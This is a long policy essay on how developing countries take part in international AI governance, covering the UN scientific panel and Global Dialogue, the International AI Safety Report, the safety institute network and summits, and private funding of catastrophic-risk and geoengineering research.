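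Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue* reports that, in more than 1,500 written submissions to the UN before the Geneva meeting, governments put building AI capacity first, while most other groups, including academics, companies and civil society, put safety first. The article doesn't separate rich governments from poor ones, so this may not be a split between South and North. But when the Assembly appointed the panel, China urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and developing countries have the most to gain from that emphasis.

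Some spending could serve both aims. The panel suggested national or regional AI safety institutes and temporary placements for regulators. These would give a country people who can test a model before a hospital or ministry uses it. An extra data centre would do less for safety, though a government might well prefer one.

### Two days in Geneva

El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended. Even if every absent UN member was among the 118 countries in the Advisory Body's count, about 90 of those countries must have attended, so in terms of attendance alone, the Dialogue largely closed the gap it was meant to close.

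The prepared statements showed less agreement. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to follow human rights law. The statement from the G77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and Japan's and Türkiye's also left out human rights. Uruguay had spoken for the G77 in New York five months earlier, but its own position evidently differed from the bloc's. Most countries wanted some coordination of rules, but the statements included little about where governments should deal with AI as a danger to peace or security. The statements agreed most on giving every country access to AI and the ability to govern it.

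This supports the worry that a forum of nearly 170 governments will agree most easily on the subject that threatens none of them. Access to AI is important, and the poorest countries have good reason to raise it. But a Dialogue that spends its two days a year on access will do little about engineered pandemics or loss of control, even though the panel's report covers both.

Civil society groups complained about the process. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes a meeting in Geneva where participants asked for more openness about who shapes the agenda and discussed what including affected communities requires beyond "symbolic participation". Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, were more positive and called the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when other forums for international cooperation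 are disappearing.

Under the resolution, the Dialogue's formal product is a non-binding summary by the co-chairs. Before the meeting, the EU asked for the summary to record disagreements as well as common ground, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue*. The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, is more ambitious. Its co-chairs will hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The Assembly will use these in its 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, when it can also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form.

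### Company jobs and donor money

Governments widely agreed in the negotiations that large technology companies should not influence the panel, but Oweke points out that four of its 40 members have their main jobs at big American ones. The members' biographies list jobs at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia, who runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, is one of the few African members who work in Africa.

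One argument for including people from industry on the panel is that companies employ many of the people who understand advanced AI. Private firms produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025, and a panel without industry members would have to rely even more on what companies choose to publish. Members must also disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated and throughout their terms. The resolution does not require anyone to publish these disclosures, so the public, including people in the Global South, cannot count on being able to check them.

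The report criticizes the companies in places. The panel wrote that developers largely design the tests of their own products, and that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* objects that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who make it. The definition does leave them out, but the panel assigned responsibility elsewhere, writing that companies' design choices determine how persuasive a chatbot is and that many decisions about training data and safeguards "sit inside private firms". Four members could still have softened or left out other criticisms without anyone outside the panel knowing.

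The panel's funding raises a related concern about donor influence. The panel thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, for money and other help essential to its work. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* notes that the panel's report gives no amounts and does not explain how the panel manages donors' influence. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts after his investigation.

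"Existing resources" evidently did not cover the work, and all three governments that filled the gap are rich. The nuclear war panel depends on Ireland and New Zealand in the same way. None of this shows that a donor changed a finding, but a modest regular budget, paid by all UN members, would remove much of the suspicion of donor influence.

Executives can also advise the UN through a separate body. Common Dreams reported that the ITU was setting up an AI for Good Global Commission, due to meet in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. Its co-chairs are Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff and Rwandan president Paul Kagame, and its members include the head of Amazon. Kagame's position gives Africa a prominent role, but governments that want to know whose advice the UN follows now have to watch both the commission and the scientific panel, and only the panel is required to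 stay independent of the companies.

### Seats without laboratories

Guterres said in comments carried by Euronews (2026) that the panel would let all states "engage on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. Every government does get the same report. The panel itself was more cautious, warning that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Germany's digital ministry can hand the report to a team of specialists. A ministry in a country with no AI strategy may have nobody to read it, and the full text is available only in English and French, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. (The summary comes in all six official UN languages.)

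Funding local AI would help, but perhaps less than supporters hope. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that a country can build its own data centres with its own firms and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models. A global fund would not by itself change who controls these technologies.

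That is a strong argument against expecting $3 billion to make Senegal independent of American technology, but a weaker one against the fund. Checking whether a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in Wolof takes some doctors who speak Wolof, a few engineers and access to the chatbot, and doesn't require making chips. A country with such staff could also supply evidence that the panel lacks, since the panel can only review existing research.

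### Advice without enforcement

According to the UN's own FAQ page, the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", and the Dialogue isn't a regulatory body either. Developing countries' participation is at the consultation level of Arnstein's ladder.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes giving the Dialogue more weight by having governments negotiate a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a single framework with annexes that they could then carry out, instead of issuing another declaration of principles. This would give small states something to bargain over, but any government that disliked a clause would have a reason to delay the Roadmap. The United States, whose participation would matter most, has already rejected the whole effort.

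Defenders can fairly answer that a binding treaty on advanced AI was not on offer in 2025, so the alternative was no universal body. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* values the panel and the Dialogue as a universal platform, unlike groups such as the G7 and the OECD. Southern governments can at least object there in public. The panel's lack of power also protects its science, because no government has to approve its findings. Neither the United States nor China could have removed the passage on loss of control.

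### An annual report on a fast-moving technology

One study cited by the panel found that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow roughly three- to eightfold in the year between two reports, so each report could soon be out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) anticipated this problem and recommended that each working group publish a report and then an update six months later, with extra reports on urgent topics. The resolution allows the panel to write thematic briefs at any time, and the members have said they plan to, on subjects including child safety and the environment. The number of briefs they publish will greatly affect how current the panel's work is.

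Most of the delay so far came before the panel existed. The Advisory Body recommended it in September 2024. Governments took 11 months to agree on its terms, and choosing and appointing the members took almost six more. The 40 members, who come from 37 countries and include 21 nationals of developing countries, published their report about four months after their first meeting. The climate panel takes five to seven years to complete a cycle.

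The G77's demand for more government involvement may account for some of the 11 months, since it was one of the main points of dispute. But its opponents also contributed to any delay, and Oweke doesn't say how much time the dispute took. If governments had guided the panel's work, as developing countries wanted, later reports would probably have taken longer.

The panel's speed also led to errors in its report. The summary says that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while the body of the report gives roughly 60 per cent, for the United States only and compared with 1940. A more awkward error concerns the Global South. The report says that the region is especially vulnerable to the misuse of AI because it has less capacity to cope, but in one place it cites a dataset of cultural stereotypes as evidence. A later passage cites other work for much the same point,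 and the claim is plausible. But it is one of the main reasons for giving these countries a say, and a few more weeks of checking might have produced better evidence for it.

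## The International AI Safety Report, the network of safety institutes and the summits

The UN panel on AI could not start until the General Assembly had agreed on it. Britain had taken a quicker route in November 2023, when it invited 27 other countries and the European Union to an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and left the rest of the world to be included later. The summit led to a regular scientific report, a network of government institutes that test AI, and further summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The founding group was small but fairly mixed, since UNCTAD classifies 13 of the 28 countries at Bletchley as developing.

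### A chair who decides and a panel that comments

The governments at Bletchley wanted a shared account of what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, who now also co-chairs the UN panel, to produce it. The UK government said the climate panel's practices helped inspire the report's rules, but these give governments much less power than the climate panel's do. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which covered the first edition, the chair picks the writers and has the final say on scope and wording. Each participating government nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice and comments on drafts. The chair seeks consensus but decides himself if there is none. Members who disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix.

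If Nigeria's nominee to the International AI Safety Report's panel thought the chapter on cyberattacks overlooked mobile money, they could raise the point at a couple of meetings and then ask for a footnote. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the panel's contribution to the 2026 edition as "technical feedback only". On the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, Nigeria's government could hold up a summary until the other governments changed a sentence.

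The usefulness of that feedback depends partly on whom a government sends. In the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list of July 2025, India's member is a professor, Kenya's is a ministry's deputy director and Nigeria's is a minister's technical adviser. The Philippines and Australia had yet to nominate anyone. Ireland's member, the deputy head of its research funding agency, described himself as a conduit to the country's AI experts, according to Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high': Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025). An official in Nairobi with a full-time job and no budget for the task would probably find it harder to gather comments from experts.

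### Fourteen nominees and one writer

Developing countries have almost half the national places on the advisory panel but hardly any on the team that writes the report. The table counts panel members by the country that nominated them, and writers and advisers by the institution listed beside their names in the 2026 edition.

| Group | Role | Total | Southern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Advisory Panel, countries only | Comments on drafts | 29 | 14 |
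| Senior advisers | Comment on drafts | 24 | 4 |
| Writing team, without the chair | Writes the report | 33 | 1 |

The one writer at a Southern institution is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing. Of the senior advisers based in the South, two are at Tsinghua University, also in Beijing, and the others are in Brazil and Chile. Two writers give no institution, and some of those at Northern universities may well have grown up in the South, so a count by nationality would probably show more Southern writers, as it did for the UN panel. Companies and civil society groups, including Qhala from Kenya and Digital Umuganda from Rwanda, also reviewed drafts, but reviewers can only comment on what others have written.

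Bengio could change this more easily than anyone at the UN could, because he appoints the writers without a vote. That power also makes the panel's near-balance less valuable, because 14 nominees could not add a paragraph to the report even if they all agreed.

The 2026 edition also covers less than its predecessor. The first looked at extreme dangers but also at bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and his colleagues dropped those four subjects, after what he called extensive consultation, to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control. This is a loss for African governments, whose joint strategy covers environmental harm. But the UN panel covers the environment, and the question of what the most advanced models might do needs 150 pages of its own. Dividing the work seems reasonable as long as both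 reports continue.

### A report every year

An interim version of the first report appeared in May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit. The full version was due by the end of that year and came out on 29 January 2025. Planning for the second edition took up roughly the first half of 2025. The team published two shorter updates in October and November 2025, and the second edition followed in February 2026. Bengio and colleagues wrote that in about a year the programming tasks AI agents could reliably complete had grown from under 10 minutes of human work to about half an hour, but that figure is now badly out of date.

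No government had to approve the wording, which must have saved a great deal of time. The small founding group probably mattered less, because the UN panel has members from more countries and also worked quickly without governments approving its text.

Britain still provides much of the staff. In 2025 the UK government promised to run the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international home. Britain's AI Security Institute shared the job for the 2026 edition with Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. As with Ireland and New Zealand on the nuclear panel, this arrangement gets the work done but makes it depend on one or two sponsors. The United States had a nominee on the panel in July 2025 but is missing from the 2026 list. Its absence did not stop publication, whereas a large country that left a consensus body could cause much more disruption.

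### Who tests the models

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and in November 2024 several governments formed a network of them, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only Kenya and Singapore count as developing countries, and Singapore is richer than most of the other members.

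The network's members compare ways of measuring what AI systems can do. In San Diego in December 2025 they discussed automated evaluations, in which software gives a model many questions or tasks and scores the results. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, reported that the preliminary consensus reflected much of what its AI centre was already doing, including a draft guide to good practice. It added that the centre would keep advocating for American interests in the network. People who bring a finished draft to meetings like this, and engineers to defend it, have a large advantage.

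Kenya was in the network from the beginning without an institute on the scale of Britain's, so the requirements for joining can't have been very strict. To take a full part, however, an institute needs engineers to write and run tests, money for computing power, and specialists who can tell whether a model's answer about a toxin would really help an attacker. Britain gave the forerunner of its institute £100 million in 2023. Few African ministries could justify spending even a small fraction of that on testing foreign software.

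Access to models is also unequal. Anyone can download and test an open model, but testing a closed model before its release requires the developer's consent, which companies have given mainly to the British and American institutes. Kenya's membership in the network doesn't oblige OpenAI or Google to give Kenyan officials early access.

Kenya has been able to contribute where access was not a problem. In 2025 it took part in a joint test, led by Singapore's institute, of two open models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts and looked at privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. Automated scoring also varied in reliability, so speakers of each language had to check the answers. A wealthy institute could hire Kiswahili speakers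 itself, but it might not think to do so if the network had no Kenyan member.

India is not a member of the network, although the network has tested models in Telugu, an Indian language, and India set up its own safety institute in 2025. Universities do much of that institute's work. India also has a seat on the Safety Report's panel, and NIST expected network discussions to continue at the New Delhi summit. India has influenced international AI policy much more by hosting that summit than by testing models.

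### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Countries behind the main text | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28, plus the EU | Declaration on frontier risks; mandate for the Safety Report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Mostly the Bletchley group | Companies' safety commitments |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 signatories | Declaration on safe, ethical, open and inclusive AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 at first, plus the EU | Declaration on sharing AI's benefits; companies' commitments on usage data and languages |

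At Bletchley, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They were mainly worried about misuse, loss of control and cyberattacks, but they also mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy. On the second day, a smaller group of leaders agreed on a statement about safety testing. Singapore was the only developing country in that group.

Six months later in Seoul, companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. Twelve companies published or updated such plans in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. The plans are mostly voluntary, but they are probably the most concrete result of any of the summits. They also came quickly from the small group, which is decent evidence for starting with few participants.

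France then invited far more countries to Paris and added subjects such as the future of work and culture. The New Delhi summit was the first in the series to be held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). India organised it around seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and cheaper access to AI. The final text, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026), is mostly about spreading benefits. A short section on "Secure and Trusted AI" recognises the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times but does not use "safety" or "risk".

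The companies' promises changed in the same direction. In New Delhi they agreed to provide more insight into how people use AI and to test models better across languages and cultures, according to the South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries. Both commitments are useful, but neither would prevent a company from releasing a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

### Did wider participation push catastrophic risk aside?

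The summits appear to support the fear that wider participation dilutes the agenda. Twenty-eight countries warned of catastrophe, and a little over two years later 87 countries signed a declaration that did not mention risk. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) credits India with having "widened the lens" from frontier dangers to development. The South Centre welcomes the change and argues that years of high-level AI meetings had marginalised many developing countries' priorities.

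The membership figures do not fit this account well, because the share of developing countries hardly changed while the contents of the texts changed almost completely. Developing countries were 46 per cent of the countries at Bletchley and about half of those that endorsed the New Delhi text, depending on how one classifies Central Asia.

Rich countries had also begun to lose interest in AI safety before India's turn to host the summit. France broadened the agenda. Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, used his speech there to mock hand-wringing about safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that same month. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reports that the network also dropped the word from its name in December 2025. The UK government's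 *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The change may not matter much, because the members still test for dangerous abilities, but eight of the ten are from the Global North, so a Southern majority cannot have been responsible for it.

The United States did endorse the New Delhi declaration. Its support may have depended partly on leaving out the words "safety" and "risk", though the final text alone isn't enough to establish that.

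A summit's host seems to explain its focus better than the number of invitees does. Before the Paris meeting, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) observed in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that each summit's focus had largely followed its host's national priorities. India is therefore partly responsible for the focus of the New Delhi summit. That summit is also a case of a Southern government shaping an international agenda, which many reformers want, though people who worry mainly about extinction may not like the result.

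Supporters of India's approach reply that access and capacity are part of safety. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, wrote in a foreword to the 2026 Safety Report that for the Global South safety is closely tied to inclusion and "institutional readiness". He did not treat this as a substitute for controlling dangerous models, and also praised testing, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments. Under these commitments, a developer promises particular safeguards if a model reaches a given level of ability. The foreword is more specific about catastrophic risk than the 87-country declaration from the summit his government hosted.

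*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, gives the reply some support. It is a student research project in Geneva based on a survey and interviews of experts, with Latin America as its main case. The experts saw catastrophic AI risk as serious and urgent. They ranked military use as the most severe danger, and they usually linked catastrophic risks to weak institutions instead of discussing them separately. People who agree to such an interview are likely to take the subject seriously already, so the findings are weak evidence of what Southern governments think.

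The argument that capacity is part of safety applies to only some of what the New Delhi summit produced. Testing safeguards in more languages is plainly safety work. The declaration's "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, could help a small regulator check a model before a hospital buys it. Principles for retraining workers and building efficient data centres are worthwhile for other reasons. None of these measures requires anyone to test models for dangerous capabilities or withhold those that fail, and a government that considers capacity part of safety should want those requirements too.

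### One institute for many countries

Countries that can't afford their own testing institute could share one. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* (Podar, 2025) summarises a report by contributors from eight Southern countries that recommends regional safety institutes to build local expertise and deal with risks early. Okolo and Raji propose regional hubs for AI governance in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta, which would train people locally and feed their work into global decisions.

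The European Union already belongs to the network as a bloc, which sets a precedent for a joint African institute. Such an institute could bring together a dozen engineers who would otherwise work alone in separate ministries. A developer that ignores a letter from one small country might also answer an institute acting for the African Union's 55 members, particularly if those members were willing to coordinate government purchasing.

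African governments have shown some political support for cooperating on AI. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed a declaration on AI, which came with a proposed $60 billion fund. But the summit focused on jobs, and the fund would pay for infrastructure and new companies. A safety institute would need only a tiny part of the fund, if governments ever finance it, but would have to compete with projects that voters can see.

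Latin America is further behind. A 2023 meeting in Santiago led to a proposal for an intergovernmental council on AI, but Ebner and colleagues found that the region still had no common framework and was unlikely to reach a binding agreement soon. They suggest starting with shared definitions of risks and an incident-reporting system, since neither requires governments or companies to disclose sensitive details. This seems sensible, and a small regional office could begin that work before anyone agreed to fund a laboratory.

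### A core group of sixteen

Velasco and colleagues proposed formalising the inner circle by splitting future summits into two tracks. Track 1, on the governance of advanced AI, would consist of leading AI countries, possibly with the main companies as observers. Track 2, on AI in the public interest, would include many more countries. The criteria for Track 1 could include a country's AI capabilities, its legal authority over leading developers, its experts and its regulations.

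Their possible members were Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Four of the 16 are developing countries, none of them in Africa or Latin America. Nine Global South countries that attended the Bletchley summit, including Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, would drop to Track 2.

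They would lose more than a place in one set of meetings. Track 1 members would choose the hosts and make up the steering committee, which could propose countries for Track 2. Hosting would rotate among regions where feasible, but only Track 1 members could bid, and Africa and Latin America would have no eligible country. Velasco and colleagues also say that the summits should actively include Southern perspectives and address Southern needs. It is hard to see how their hosting rule would help with that. (Adan, who had made the case for including the Global South in 2023, was one of the many co-authors, but the memo notes that not every author agreed with every recommendation.)

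The argument for the smaller group is that it could reach firm agreements on a subject no other forum concentrates on, while poorer countries already have the UN for wider questions. This is somewhat persuasive for a measure such as a joint rule on testing models before release, because most of the governments that would have to enforce it are on the list. Okolo and Raji object that countries should help originate agreements, not just sign what others have drafted. A government in Track 2 would be more or less limited to signing.

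The summits' record doesn't show that Track 1 needs to be as small as 16 members. The Bletchley summit, attended by 28 countries and the EU, produced a declaration naming catastrophic harm, which China, India, Kenya and the United States all accepted. Binding rules would be harder to agree on than a declaration, but adding Brazil and Kenya would bring Track 1 to only 18 members and give both missing regions a possible host.

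## Private funders of catastrophic risk research

Private donors pay for much of the research on catastrophic risks, and a few people who got rich in technology provide a large part of the money. Donors may fund whomever they like and have no duty to include anyone. A scientist they overlook has no recourse like that of a government left out of a summit, which can complain to the host or take the matter to the UN.

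The biggest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It directed over $1 billion across all its causes that year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its main backer is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

### Many funds, few donors

The estimates below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people seeking grants. They cover AI safety, except for Coefficient's figure for 2026, which covers all catastrophic risks.

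| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How it finds projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mostly its own research, some open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | No way to apply |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Mostly its own research |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Mostly its own research |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | No unsolicited requests |
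| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Open applications |

Funding has grown quickly. According to Cremer and Kemp, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million in total for work on risks from AI by December 2021. Coefficient's main AI fund lists $324 million for 2025 alone.

The field is less varied than it looks from the number of funds, because some funds share donors. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is providing the rest. Both men are also backing a new fund called Lightcone Commons. A group that is turned down by one fund may therefore be applying to the same donors when it tries another.

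Funders can do well by looking for projects instead of waiting for applications. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students connected with Stanford were running on the side. It became MATS, which now trains around 100 AI safety researchers at a time. But AI safety funders were much more likely to hear about students at Stanford than about a similar group in Kampala.

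### Under one per cent for the South

Seven lists of grants from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, dating from about 2023 to June 2025, give a rough idea of how much money reaches the Global South. Excluding duplicates, the lists contain 88 grants for work on AI risks, biosecurity and other catastrophic risks. The table sorts these grants by where the recipient is based.

| Recipients | Grants | Amount | Share of money |
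|---|---|---|---|
| Based in the Global South | 2 | $1.04 million | 0.7% |
| Based in Spain, working on Latin America | 1 | $0.21 million | 0.2% |
| All others | 85 | $138.8 million | 99.1% |

The two Global South grants, which appear in separate Open Philanthropy lists, were $652,465 for Condor Camp, a summer programme for Brazilian students, and $390,155 for an AI fellowship at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. No grants went to Africa or to developing countries in Asia.

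The sample is small and not random. Good Ventures' database has 2,289 grants on all subjects, and one more Southern grant of $1 million would have roughly doubled the share. Two very large grants, to the training organisation BlueDot Impact and to Longview, lower the percentage, but without them it would still be only about 1 per cent. Some money given to Northern groups also reaches people in the South. BlueDot, for example, runs courses with a group in Buenos Aires. The true share could easily be two or three times the estimate and still be very small.

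Coefficient can find and fund Southern institutions when it thinks the problem is there. The same lists include $2 million for an Indian research centre's work on air pollution, almost twice the total of the two Southern grants for catastrophic risks. Difficulty in vetting distant organisations therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason there are so few of those grants.

Funders of catastrophic risk work probably think that most of the people who can reduce the danger are outside the Global South. Founders Pledge, which raised $10.8 million for its catastrophic risk programme in 2025, pays for unofficial talks between the United States, China and Russia. A safety method that OpenAI adopts would also protect people in Malawi. This argument is reasonable for the most advanced AI models but weaker for food reserves or disease surveillance, which have to exist in the countries that use them.

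### Southern groups and Northern money

The ILINA Program in Nairobi runs seminars and research fellowships for Africans working on AI governance and extreme risks. Its researchers wrote some of the papers on why Southern countries matter to AI governance and what they stand to lose. None of the 88 sampled grants went to ILINA, but the sample is too small to rule out funding from Coefficient. The Global Center on AI Governance, which also runs an African observatory on AI, has added a hub on AI safety, peace and security.

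In Latin America, the largest group is probably the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, with a couple of hundred members. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a survey by a Brazilian researcher, describes its courses, its six-month research scholarship and its members' papers on how to supervise AI systems. Much of the work comes from weekend hackathons. The survey found no university laboratory in the region devoted to technical AI safety, so promising weekend projects have nowhere to develop into several years of research.

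Some of this research would be difficult to do from California. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil built MiJaBench, which tests how models respond to harmful requests, in English and Portuguese, that target different minority groups. Writing such a test requires knowledge of Brazilian insults and prejudices. The researchers found that whether a model refuses can depend heavily on which group the request targets.

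Nearly all the money for safety work in the region comes from abroad, mostly from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Open Philanthropy contributed roughly $800,000 to building up the field, according to the survey, but its grants for Condor Camp and the ITAM fellowship alone total more than that. Both programmes, the only Southern recipients in the sample, have since closed.

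Dependence on a few donors makes these groups fragile. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its founder's philanthropy ended too, and groups across Latin America had to cancel outreach. This dependence also makes local universities wary of appearing to serve someone else's agenda. National science councils could help with both problems, but those in Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico have no identifiable budget for AI safety.

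### What the Observatorio could afford to study

The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), a Spain-based organisation that advises Spanish-speaking governments on catastrophic risks, has had to fit its work to what donors would pay for. Argentina invited the organisation, then called Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, to contribute to the country's national risk plan for 2024–2030. The organisation expected the plan to be the first in the world with a section on a sudden loss of sunlight. At about the same time, its main fundraising failed, and private donors kept it open while it looked for another $87,000.

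ORCG says it mapped biosafety needs across Latin America in 2024. In its Manifund funding request, it says it also took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Open Philanthropy gave it $212,510 for a project tracking AI risks.

ORCG then ran short of money again. In an emergency appeal, it said it had secured funds for AI governance but might have to stop all its other work unless it raised at least $55,000 within a month. The projects at risk included a biosecurity workshop in Mexico, work with Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica on emerging risks, and a campaign to get Brazil to plan for feeding people after a nuclear war.

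Brazil is a major food exporter, so its plans for a nuclear winter could affect dozens of importing countries. The campaign would have cost $50,000 to $85,000. Coefficient Giving has a separate fund for catastrophic risk work outside its AI and biosecurity programmes, but even that fund focuses mainly on AI and bioengineering, according to its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*. Donors may have had good reasons for preferring the AI projects, but nobody in Brazil took part in the decision to put off the food plan.

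### The Degrees Initiative

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, most likely by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. It might prevent some of the worst effects of climate change, but it could also shift rainfall, and temperatures would rise very fast if governments suddenly stopped it. One powerful country might be able to make the decision for everyone. Most of the research has come from the United States and Europe.

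The Degrees Initiative, a British non-profit, pays scientists in developing countries to study how solar geoengineering would affect their own regions. It grew out of a project started in 2010 by the Royal Society, the Environmental Defense Fund and The World Academy of Sciences, which promotes science in developing countries. Its first call for proposals, in 2018, offered about $400,000 from Open Philanthropy. Eight teams, including groups in Argentina, Bangladesh, Benin, Jamaica and South Africa, won grants averaging about $50,000. In 2023 the Initiative announced about $900,000 more for research in 15 countries.

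Applicants choose which local effects to study, such as drought, disease or river flow. The Initiative sets the subject, solar geoengineering, and funds computer modelling but not outdoor experiments. It also runs the selection, which it did in the first round with The World Academy of Sciences. Several early studies used simulations designed by an American research centre. A team in Cape Town could therefore study how a given amount of cooling would affect the city's reservoirs, but it did not choose that amount.

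The results are mixed. In 2020, Romaric Odoulami and colleagues at the University of Cape Town found that geoengineering could offset about 90 per cent of the projected increase in the risk of droughts like the one that nearly emptied the city's reservoirs in 2018. In 2022, Colin Carlson and colleagues, working with scientists in Bangladesh, found that geoengineering could protect people in the East African highlands from malaria but increase transmission in lowland Africa and southern Asia. Extreme warming would make some places too hot for malaria, with a projected fall of nearly a billion in the number of people at risk by 2070, and geoengineering would cancel that fall.

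### Does the money buy approval?

Critics say that such grants make Northern projects appear to have Southern support. In 2023 Chukwumerije Okereke, a Nigerian scholar of climate governance, objected in The New York Times to turning Africa into a testing ground for geoengineering. A less dramatic complaint seems stronger, which is that the grants draw scientists away from work their governments may need more. A grant of $50,000 is a lot of money for a climate department in Benin, and the scientists who take it have less time for flood defences or drought-resistant crops.

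Supporters of the research reply that developing countries have the most to gain or lose and shouldn't have to rely on Northern studies. The Bangladeshi scientist Atiq Rahman and 11 co-signatories made this case in *Nature* in 2018, though one co-signatory, Andy Parker, runs the Initiative. Grantees can also point out that computer modelling doesn't make any place a testing ground. The Initiative takes no position on whether anyone should use the technology.

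The malaria paper does not appear to promote geoengineering, and African governments have not become noticeably more favourable to it. In August 2023, months after the second round of grants, Africa's environment ministers called for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. At the UN Environment Assembly the following year, African countries were among the opponents of a Swiss proposal for an expert group on the subject.

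The claim that the grants buy political approval looks weak so far. The complaint about scientists' time is harder to answer, because the donor chose the subject before any scientist from the Global South applied. A fund that let the same teams study whichever climate danger worried them most would show how many would still choose geoengineering.

### Ways to share the decisions

*Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman, Beard and colleagues, 2023), signed by 18 researchers, called for more varied approaches to existential risk. It proposed that the community share the power to support different approaches, instead of leaving it to "a few actors and funders". The signatories argued that the evidence about these risks is so thin that it makes sense to bet on several approaches. They accepted that this would take time and money and cause more conflict.

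The statement did not specify how funders should give up power, or to whom. One online critic asked the signatories to name the approaches they thought people were neglecting. Another commenter warned that loud and well-organised groups tend to crowd out others once a field opens up. None of the institutions the signatories listed was in the Global South, so a community that shared power only among people like them would still exclude most of the world.

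The easiest change would be to add reviewers from Africa, Asia or Latin America. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already uses twelve part-time recommenders, and a few more would cost little. A reviewer who knows the universities in Nairobi could vouch for an applicant who is unknown in California. But the fund's two donors make the final decision, so they could disregard this advice.

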